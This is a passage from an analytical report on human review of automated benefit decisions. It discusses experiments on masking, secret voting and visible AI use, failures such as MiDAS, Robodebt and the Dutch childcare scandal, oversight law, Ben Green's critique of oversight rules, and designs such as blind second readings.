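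Prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews. They leaned toward charging in 68 percent of these cases but charged in 57 percent after seeing the full file. They changed their decision in about a third of the cases, and switched from charging to not charging about twice as often as the reverse. The researchers suggest that masking may have made suspects seem less like people, or that prosecutors expected the full file to contain more evidence than it did. Prosecutors may also have chosen "charge" when unsure, to avoid explaining a later switch from dismissal to charges. A benefit agency should take the first possibility seriously, because a reviewer who sees only "Applicant 1" might be harsher too. But the full file also contained new evidence, so the drop in charging does not measure the effect of masking alone.

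Masking made no clear difference to final charging rates, either overall or by race. It had little to correct, since the office's earlier decisions showed no significant racial gap once the researchers accounted for the facts of the cases. The trial was also not fully randomized, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review.

California has since required race-blind charging statewide, and Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, describes plans for a large randomized trial. The trial's registration, also called *Blind Justice*, lists it as "in development".

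Child protection decisions are closer to benefit decisions. Some agencies use "blind removals", which aim to keep race out of the decision to take a child from home. *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) found no evidence that this changed the already small racial gap in removal decisions, but it made removals take much longer. Black children were overrepresented in foster care mainly because agencies investigated their families more often, which masking race at the removal stage could not change.

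Benefit agencies could have the same problem. If a fraud model sends too many immigrants' files to review, hiding their nationality from the reviewer won't reduce the number sent. Hiding addresses could even conceal the fault, because the reviewer could no longer notice that most of her flagged files came from one neighborhood.

Masking would be easiest when a reviewer checks pay stubs against a benefit calculation before authorization, because the reviewer doesn't need a name. It would be much harder where eligibility depends on age, disability, immigration status or who lives in the home, and almost impossible in an interview. Benefit decisions also involve less discretion than charging decisions, so prejudice may affect them less. If masking delays benefits as it delayed removals, eligible families will wait longer for food or rent money.

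### Hiding the reviewer from the community

Villagers usually know who reviews the list, but they need not know how each reviewer voted. The follow-up trial in 181 Ethiopian villages uses secret votes. *Can Participatory Community-Based Targeting Improve Trust and Social Cohesion?* (Abay, 2025) describes the design, and *Community Participation, Targeting Performance, and Administrative Capture in Community-Based Targeting* (Abay, Meles and Nigus, 2025) appears to register the same experiment with different outcomes.

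The leaders divide imaginary money in 61 villages and real money in another 66. In the remaining 54, they divide real money but the residents can overrule them.

In the voting villages, the leaders present their proposal to at least two thirds of the households. They must disclose the budget, how much they are keeping for themselves, each proposed payment and their reasons. Residents then vote anonymously. A household the leaders chose needs support from at least half of the voters to keep its place. If it falls short, residents can replace it with a household they have nominated, which also needs half of the votes. An eligible family that the leaders left out can therefore get in only if the voters reject another household.

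Secret voting could correct errors or cause them. Suppose 15 residents vote on whether the chief's cousin, who isn't poor, should stay on the list of recipients, and 9 want him off. In a show of hands, 4 of the 9 might be too frightened to vote against him, and he would stay with 10 votes. In a secret ballot he would get only 6 and be removed, which corrects an inclusion error. But 9 voters might also dislike a poor widow, and 4 of them might be ashamed to vote against her openly. A secret ballot would then remove her and create an exclusion error. The voters are also potential recipients, so some may gain by voting a neighbor off.

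The trial will measure errors, the leaders' share, and how much residents trust the leaders. But it can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the voting villages also get a public meeting and full disclosure. Isolating it would require another group of villages that vote by a show of hands. The trial may also miss a real change in accuracy, since Abay acknowledges that the sample is smaller than needed to compare the share of poor households each method reaches. Neither registration reports results.

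An agency with professional reviewers can withhold their names from applicants and still record them internally. This preserves some accountability because a supervisor can trace a run of bad denials to one person. But the supervisor has to look for the pattern, and an applicant who has only a case number can't point out that the same official has refused her twice.

### When others can see who follows the AI

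Two experiments tested how people use AI advice when someone else can see whether they followed it. Participants sorted 50 blurred photographs, not benefit claims, into 16 categories. After each choice, they saw an AI recommendation that they could adopt in place of their own answer. They knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork. A human resources specialist scored them, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same help.

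All 220 participants in Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with other people's, which could affect only their pride.

| Experiment | Switched to the AI's answer: use hidden | Use visible | Final accuracy: use hidden | Use visible |
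|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upwork job** | 30.5% | 26.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| **Video call** | 44.0% | 39.5% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

In both experiments, people who knew that others could see their AI use rejected more of the AI's advice and made more mistakes. The Upwork workers did not become better at spotting bad recommendations. When Almog randomly canceled 14 percent of the switches made by workers whose AI use was hidden, their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose use was visible. He estimates that in the video-call experiment, the answers people kept instead of the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time.

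The Upwork workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked some of them to score one another, and paid them in a way that rewarded attention only to accuracy. They still took off about 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use, and added about one for each percentage point of accuracy. The AI is right 85 percent of the time. In Almog's model, a worker facing such an evaluator gets the best score by following the AI only when her confidence in her own answer is below 49 percent (0.85 − 0.36). A worker who is 60 percent sure would keep her answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

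Telling the workers that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference. Many seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. When they could choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback, 12 percent of those whose AI use was hidden chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26 percent of the others. The video-call experiment found a much stronger effect among participants who weren't white, but the Upwork experiment didn't, so that result may be due to chance.

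In the Polish job centers, visibility seems to have had the opposite effect. Clerks there feared trouble if they overrode the computer's profile, so they had reason to accept it. The effect of visibility probably depends on whether the people who see the decisions think worse of reviewers who agree with the software or of those who override it. When the software recommends denial, visible choices could lead to more approvals, some of them wrong, if supervisors look down on staff who "just click accept". If supervisors question every override, visible choices would leave more wrongful denials in place.

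### Tennis umpires and public correction

Visible correction can also change which mistakes people make. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) studied the introduction of Hawk-Eye review in men's professional tennis in 2006. When a player challenges an official's call that a ball was in or out, Hawk-Eye, a camera system, shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed. If the call was wrong, the officials must reverse it in front of the crowd. The roles are usually reversed in benefits decisions, where people check software.

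Reversing a mistaken "in" call usually settles the point, but a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. The officials therefore had a reason to call close balls in. Among balls landing within 20 millimeters of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

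For balls within 100 millimeters of the line, the raw figures per 100 calls were:

| | Without review | With review, before correction | With review, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken "in" calls** | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| **Mistaken "out" calls** | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| **All mistakes** | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The officials' initial calls did not become less accurate overall, which could have happened if they had relied on the cameras to catch their mistakes. After the researchers accounted for differences between matches, the initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, which could be due to chance. But the overall rate does not show the shift toward mistaken "in" calls. The researchers calculate that, assuming that correcting a call has no drawbacks, this shift makes review less valuable when a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm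 as a mistaken "out" call.

Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the data cover only seven tournaments without review. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without it, the shift was smaller and could have been chance. Changes within matches offer some further support. After a public reversal, officials' close calls moved away from the mistake they had just made, especially if it was a mistaken "out" call. The study can't separate the effect of the embarrassment of a public reversal from the effect of the trouble of sorting out the point.

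In a benefit office that discussed every wrongful approval at staff meetings but never mentioned denials reversed on appeal, the mix of errors might similarly shift toward exclusion errors, even as the total fell.

### One denied household and two reviewers

None of these studies tested anonymity in the review of automated benefit decisions, so the following comparison rests on reasoning alone. Suppose a formula denies cash to a mother of three because an old survey lists a husband who earns a wage. He has since left and sends no money, so she qualifies. Her case could go to a village committee that includes the husband's brother, or to an official in a remote office who has the survey, the score and a letter from her.

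| Arrangement | Village committee | Remote office |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide nothing** | Members know that the husband left, but his brother may press them to say otherwise. | The official can ask for proof, but her name or district may affect how far he believes her. |
| **Hide the applicant** | Members either guess who she is or lose the knowledge that would help her. | The official loses little if he can still see her letter and request proof through a colleague. |
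| **Hide the reviewer** | The family can't retaliate, if the village can keep the members' names secret. She can't object that one of them is the brother. | Nobody can threaten or bribe the official, but she can't tell whether the same person keeps refusing her. |
| **Hide the choice** | Members can contradict the brother in a secret vote, but anyone with a grudge can vote against her. | The official can override the denial without standing out, but his supervisor can't see if he denies everyone. |

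If the letter is false and the husband still lives at home, the denial is correct and the danger is a wrongful override. A committee that can't identify the family can't tell that the letter is false. A committee that votes secretly can refuse a friend without a quarrel. In the remote office, hiding the official's name would protect him from pressure to approve, but hiding his decisions from his supervisor would make it easier for him to approve the wife's claim without asking for proof.

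## When reviewers cannot correct the decision

To correct an error she has detected, a reviewer needs evidence of the correct answer, time to look at it, authority to change the decision and a way to stop the harm. Suppose each is available for 80 percent of the errors she detects, independently of the others. She can then correct only about 41 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and none if one of the four is always missing.

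Five failures of automated benefit systems show how reviewers can end up unable to correct a decision. For each, it helps to ask where in the process the reviewer was and what the reviewer could do.

### Michigan: investigators who applied the computer's rules

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the fraud-detection system described in the first section, in October 2013. The software looked for differences between the wages employers reported and what claimants had said. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from December 2020, describes what happened when it found one. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, the agency's rules required a finding that she had deliberately misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even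 if she also said she hadn't meant to give false information. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could later take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Some of the differences came from averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earns each week. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, her $6,000 comes to about $462 a week, so she seems to have hidden income in every week she claimed.

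The state later rechecked the fraud findings:

| Review | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First results, December 2016** | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| **Final results, August 2017** | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| **Final results, August 2017** | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The figure in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from the first row, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts behind it. The other two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The fair comparison is between 85 and 44 percent. People sometimes compare 93 percent with 44 percent, but those figures come from different stages of the recheck.

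Even that comparison doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. The recheck also left out nearly 5,000 cases that people had already appealed. And in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to, but the agency had wrongly called the overpayment fraud and added a penalty.

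Still, investigators had been involved in roughly 9,900 findings that the state later reversed. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reports that 72 percent of the reversals involved averaged wages. An investigator could have caught that mistake by asking the employer for weekly pay.

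The court record suggests why so many didn't. Staff could make the fraud determination, but they applied the same logic trees as the software, and the trees required a fraud finding when a claimant didn't reply. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case on Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped collecting benefits almost a year earlier. She did not answer the questionnaire in her online account. A year later the agency demanded $34,475 from her, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which may have been careless but is not evidence of what she intended when she claimed benefits.

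In another claimant's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud determinations. But in the log, each change of stage was labeled "batch", which marks an automatic step. The changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

CSG, a consulting firm, had instead recommended that MiDAS propose a decision and an examiner review it, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. The state later reversed many of the fraud findings, so some of that reluctance was probably good judgment.

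Other officials who might have limited the harm had even less power. The court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that the head of the collections unit could not stop a collection. When claimants phoned to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between toll-free numbers. The head of the policy unit testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice. The director eventually turned off the automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. It had been running for almost two years.

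The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automated decisions.

### Australia: the check moves to the claimant

The scheme known as Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments, used the same kind of averaging over a longer period. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. A man who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight,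 including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

Officials had long known that a mismatch with tax data did not prove a debt. Before Robodebt, a mismatch led a compliance officer to review the file by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints part of the official inquiry's report. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt sent debt notices to 526,000 people, and officers would have needed about 26 years to review that many files at the earlier rate.

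The scheme instead left it to claimants to disprove the average. They knew when they had worked but needed old payslips to show it, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a notice in 2017 might have to find payslips from a café job six years earlier, and if she couldn't, the scheme used the average.

Staff who saw the problem could not correct it in individual cases. The commission found that the system consisted of fixed business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Warnings to superiors did not work either. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes a compliance branch manager who objected in 2014 that the proposal was untested. Other public servants told the commission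 they had felt silenced, and some left.

The government expected the scheme to save billions of dollars, which helps explain why warnings had so little effect. An officer who corrected one debt reduced the savings slightly, but an official who stopped the averaging would have removed most of the reason for the scheme. In terms of the approval threshold, the department as a whole had far more to lose from canceling a false debt than from pursuing one.

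The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found that income averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry also found that the scheme had contributed to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. Refunds years later could not undo that harm. The TRT World article also reports a further settlement of A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

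### The Netherlands: a score without reasons and a rule without degrees

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the tax authority's model scored applications for the risk that they were wrong, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones before the decision. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

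She therefore knew that the software had flagged a family as suspicious, but not whether the reason was a strange childcare bill or the mother's passport. If she looked for a fault in the papers and found none, she could not tell whether the software was wrong or she had missed something.

But an explanation would have solved only part of the problem. The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked it afterwards. For years it interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A family that received €10,000 and could document all but €300 of its payments therefore owed back the whole €10,000, when a proportionate rule might have cost it a few hundred euros.

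An official who was sure the parents were honest still had to apply that rule. The country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019, so an appeal usually didn't help. The demand for €10,000 was correct under the rule, and a more careful review would only have confirmed it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of these families an unprecedented injustice. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month.

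### The United Kingdom: payment stops first

In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to find parents who had left the country and were no longer entitled to child benefit. If the records seemed to show that a parent had gone abroad and not come back, HMRC stopped the payments first and left the parent to give an explanation, which an official considered only afterwards.

The travel records were incomplete. Polish Express, relaying reports in the Guardian, describes a family who never boarded their flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another parent had traveled to bring home her husband's remains, and the record of her return was missing. A phone call before the payment date could easily have cleared up either mistake.

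Polish Express, citing the Guardian, reports that HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 parents, of whom 17,048 turned out to be entitled. Just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. So about 72 percent of the suspensions were wrong even if every open case later turned out to be justified. Among settled cases, the figure was about 94 percent.

Once a parent replied, staff had the evidence and authority to correct the decision, and they restored thousands of payments. The yield formula counts each of these as a corrected error. But a mother who missed two months of payments may have borrowed to buy food, and back pay doesn't cover the interest. The formula also leaves out eligible parents who never managed to reply. HMRC hoped to save £350 million over five years, a figure that does not include what families lost while they waited.

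### South Africa: an appeal to the same data

In 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the agency checked their income automatically against bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had put the target group at about 18.3 million. The gap is very large, but it doesn't measure wrongful denials, because some people in that group may never have applied.

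One problem was that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. If a woman's sister sent her R500 to buy shoes for a niece, the bank record would show the R500 but not what it was for.

The appeal was also online and relied on the same kind of database check. In this example, the second check would find the same deposit and reach the same result. The appeal gave nobody a way to learn why the money had arrived, and it excluded anyone who could not manage the online form.

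In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that the government has to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for August 25, 2026.

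### What the law demands of a reviewer

Lawmakers know that an agency can put a person into the process without giving her anything useful to do. Several laws therefore try to define real human involvement, though they set different requirements:

| Law | What it covers | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| **EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22** | Significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing | Under official guidance, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the result |
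| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | High-risk AI, including systems public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits | Understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| **UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** | Significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement" | Hear the person's objections and reconsider the decision on request |
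| **US due process, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970)** | Ending welfare payments | Hold a hearing before the payments stop, decide impartially on the evidence and give reasons |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The British data regulator similarly warned that a rubber stamp isn't enough. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organization that receives the score relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could cover a fraud score that caseworkers almost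 always follow, even if a caseworker signs every letter.

**The AI Act** requires the company that builds the system to make oversight possible, and the agency to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither has to show that reviewers catch any particular share of errors. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for benefit systems to December 2, 2027. These duties may also not cover some of the worst systems, because the Act is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. For example, the Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's main operation was a division by 26. Article 22 covers automated decisions of any kind, including those made by such software.

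The UK's 2025 law is more permissive than the rule it replaced. It lets organizations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them object and provide human intervention when asked. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far profiling determined the result. But people might not object until after their payments have stopped, so these safeguards would not necessarily have spared the child-benefit families their missed payments.

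**American hearing rights** place the greatest demands on a reviewer, because she must hear the person before the harm begins. But the Supreme Court later adopted a test that weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so not every benefit requires a full hearing in advance. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* reproduces a 2023 appeals ruling in the MiDAS litigation. The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them of fraud, and it took their money months or years later. The court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeals available to these plaintiffs were inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices violated the Constitution.

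Federal agencies can set stricter rules. In 2015 the US Department of Labor told Michigan that an automated system could not make a fraud finding, which required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. Michigan then banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. But an investigator who looks at the discrepancy, sees no reply and applies the old logic tree might satisfy the wording of the ban without adding any judgment.

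The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires human oversight and a way to appeal when federal agencies use "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in decisions about access to benefits. The memo doesn't directly govern the state offices that decide SNAP and unemployment claims.

When the law requires human review, the software also has to be set up to follow that requirement. After Robodebt, Australia passed a law in 2022 to make sure that a person considered jobseekers' circumstances before their payments stopped. The national ombudsman found that a compliance system still canceled 964 people's payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*.

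### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that such rules can do harm even when agencies obey them. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" oversight. His argument has five steps:

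1. Governments accept algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects people only if the overseer can catch errors and bias, and can allow for individual circumstances.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that overseers cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition still reassures lawmakers, courts and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or abandoned.
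5. When the algorithm causes harm, managers and vendors can blame the overseer, who had little control over it.

He argues for the third step by taking each type of rule in turn. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "accept". Giving reviewers discretion often makes decisions worse, because people tend to override algorithms at the wrong moments. The measures usually meant to make oversight "meaningful" don't reliably help. Studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

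The Los Angeles chatbot experiment, published after Green's paper, fits the third step well. The child-protection studies, including the Allegheny County study that Green acknowledges, fit less well because those workers had information that the software lacked. The step therefore holds best where the reviewer sees only what the software has processed, as in South Africa's appeals, or has to apply the software's rule, as in Michigan.

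For the fourth step, Green uses a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to address them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, so one that is not allowed to change any is useless. If the court didn't trust the tool to improve sentences, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

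Green finds a similar problem in guidance that treats decisions as solely automated when reviewers agree with the software too often. If the software is accurate, such guidance could push reviewers to reject correct advice. If the software is so poor that people must override it regularly, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

It is harder to show that oversight rules *cause* agencies to adopt bad systems. Neither Robodebt, which went ahead after the government had removed most of the manual checks, nor South Africa's automated checks depended on a promise of human review. Green's claim is more convincing for tools that officials defend by pointing to staff oversight. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm's precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its faults.

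Green's main example of the fifth step is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The MiDAS lawsuit is an example from benefits. Two contractors, CSG and the software company FAST, argued that there was no case against them because MiDAS had not decided the plaintiffs' claims alone. If the court had agreed, a few clicks by examiners would have protected the contractors who helped build the process. The court rejected the argument because the examiners had applied the same logic trees.

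But blame doesn't always move down to frontline staff. Cahoo and the others sued contractors and senior officials, and the Robodebt commission directed its criticism at senior public servants, ministers and institutions. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), wants it decided in advance that the agency is accountable, whatever its vendor or AI did. That would address Green's fifth step, but it wouldn't make the reviewer better at catching errors.

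### What would go unheard without a reviewer

The main reply to Green is that an agency learns some facts only when a person listens to the applicant. Travel databases did not record the seizure at the airport, and bank records did not show why a sister gave money. Better software would not have helped much, because the information was not in the data. An agency that removes its reviewers because they are bad at checking algorithms may leave applicants with no one to explain themselves to.

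Some legal questions also call for that explanation. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to establish whether someone had misled the agency on purpose. One plaintiff admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. An official could have asked her how it happened and compared her answer with her earlier reports. The official might still have misjudged her intent, but a rule that treats silence or a ticked box as proof of intent doesn't assess intent at all.

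Green accepts part of this reply. He says governments should not simply drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone, and he objects to rigid software because it can't respond to unusual circumstances. But he also suggests that an agency should redesign an algorithm that ignores relevant facts, or stop using it. Redesign can only partly fix a benefits algorithm, because nobody can list in advance every reason why a deposit is not income or a passenger did not fly. The agency could stop using the algorithm, but caseworkers would then usually decide more slowly and make mistakes of their own.

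The reply also supports only review in which the reviewer can hear the applicant, take new evidence and act on it. It does not support review by an official who sees a score without reasons, or an appeal that rechecks the same database. Nor does it show that the reviewer will notice when an algorithm is wrong about someone who stays silent. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who judge an algorithm's output at the moment of decision, while the reply concerns people who learn something from the applicant. An agency may need both kinds of review, and an official who is good at one may be poor at the other.

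Green points out that a right to human review after the decision also puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed. In Michigan, many people learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

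## Review designs and the evidence for them

Reviewers need to catch mistaken fraud findings early because some people learn of a finding only after the appeal deadline. An agency can make reviewers more likely to catch these mistakes by changing what they see first, which cases they get and what happens to the errors they find. These changes address different failures, so an agency may need several.

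### A provisional judgment before the advice

In the Los Angeles chatbot experiment, caseworkers often accepted wrong suggestions on questions that most of them could have answered correctly alone. An agency can guard against this by having the reviewer read the file and record a provisional decision, with a short reason, before she sees the software's output. If the two differ, she rechecks the disputed point before making a final decision.

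*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested the order of these steps in a simulation of welfare eligibility. Four open-source language models played the reviewers and made 16,070 decisions, while a mathematical model tracked their attention and trust. When the recommendation came first, the reviewers corrected fewer errors in routine cases, with a difference of 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points depending on the model.

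The paper presents these figures as a sign of the likely direction of the effect, not as an estimate of how people would behave. A language model's answer depends on everything in its prompt, so an earlier recommendation may influence it for reasons that have little to do with human psychology. In the simulation, more accurate software also made reviewers depend on it more in unusual cases, but only when the advice came first.

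This design requires reviewers to read every case in full, including the many that the software gets right. It fails if they enter any answer just to see the software's advice, or if they cling to their first answer. A disagreement with the software is a good reason to look at the case again, but it is not enough reason to override. Suppose the software is right in 90 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the reviewer in 75 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 300 cases. The software will be right in 225 of those and the reviewer in 75, so if she always kept her own answer, she would correct 75 errors and add 225.

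### Specific flags instead of whole-case searches

When a flag points to a specific entry, the reviewer can check that entry against its source document instead of searching the whole file. She then corrects the entry or dismisses the flag. In Chohlas-Wood's SNAP simulation, flags saved much staff time, though the result depended on how many of them marked actual errors.

The US Social Security Administration has used software called Insight to flag possible errors in draft disability decisions. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that Insight can raise more than 30 kinds of flag. Some errors are simple to detect, such as a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist. Others are harder, such as a finding that a claimant can do a job despite an impairment that rules it out. The agency found that decisions became faster and had fewer errors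 as staff adopted Insight, but nobody evaluated the software rigorously, so the improvement may have had other causes.

Software flags also take a lot of preparation. Social Security's internal appeals body mapped the issues that arise in 2,000 types of decision and sorted the reasons for returning cases into 156 kinds of error. But the Insight software reads only the draft decision, not the evidence behind it, so it can't detect that a judge misread a medical record if the decision is consistent.

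### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

The Dutch officials who checked high-risk childcare claims saw a family's score without the reasons for it. An agency could instead show the main reasons beside each output, so the reviewer can compare them with the file.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) summarizes an online experiment that Walter ran with two colleagues. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants recognize the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Someone can realize that advice is wrong without knowing the right answer. Feedback on past decisions helped participants both spot the bias and decide well.

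Walter expects feedback to help most when the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same. Benefit rules change often, and agencies seldom learn whether a decision was right, so they would have to produce feedback from audits or other cases with known answers. Explanations are easier to provide than feedback once the software can produce them, but reviewers need time to read them, and they can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

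A confidence score is meant to show the reviewer which outputs need a closer look. To test whether the scores are reliable, an agency can take audited cases, group the outputs by score and count how many were right. About 70 of every 100 outputs with a score of 70 percent should be correct. The agency has to repeat this test whenever the vendor changes the model. Yorke found that even technical choices that barely affect accuracy can change the scores. A display based on unreliable scores could lead reviewers to skip cases in which the software gave a wrong output a high score.

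### A second reader who does not see the first decision

A second reader who can see that a colleague denied a claim may simply agree. In a blind second reading, the system hides both the colleague's decision and the software's output. The second reader decides from the same evidence, and the two readers then discuss any disagreement or pass it to a third person.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, tested a related idea, peer review, in a randomized trial with food-safety inspectors in the Seattle area. The county randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review (Ho and Elias 2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). These inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, scored violations independently and then compared their results. According to Ho, they did this one day a week for 16 weeks, each time with a randomly chosen colleague.

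The inspectors cited major violations differently in 60 percent of the joint inspections, even when they had seen the same conditions and agreed on the risks. Peer review increased the number of violations detected by 17 to 19 percent and made the inspectors more consistent. The county also wrote standards for common violations that inspectors had scored inconsistently and trained the inspectors to apply them, which may account for some of the improvement. Inspectors still differed substantially from one another.

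This is strong evidence that colleagues can change one another's work, but it doesn't show how much a blind second reading would improve benefit decisions. The inspectors also discussed their differences, which may have helped as much as the independent scoring. Finding more violations is also only one kind of improvement, since a benefit office could find 18 percent more overpayments and still miss every wrongful denial.

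Peer review took up a fifth of each participating inspector's working week. Ho and colleagues warn that it can also fail, because a group could settle on a wrong reading of policy and approve one another's mistakes.

### Planted cases with known errors

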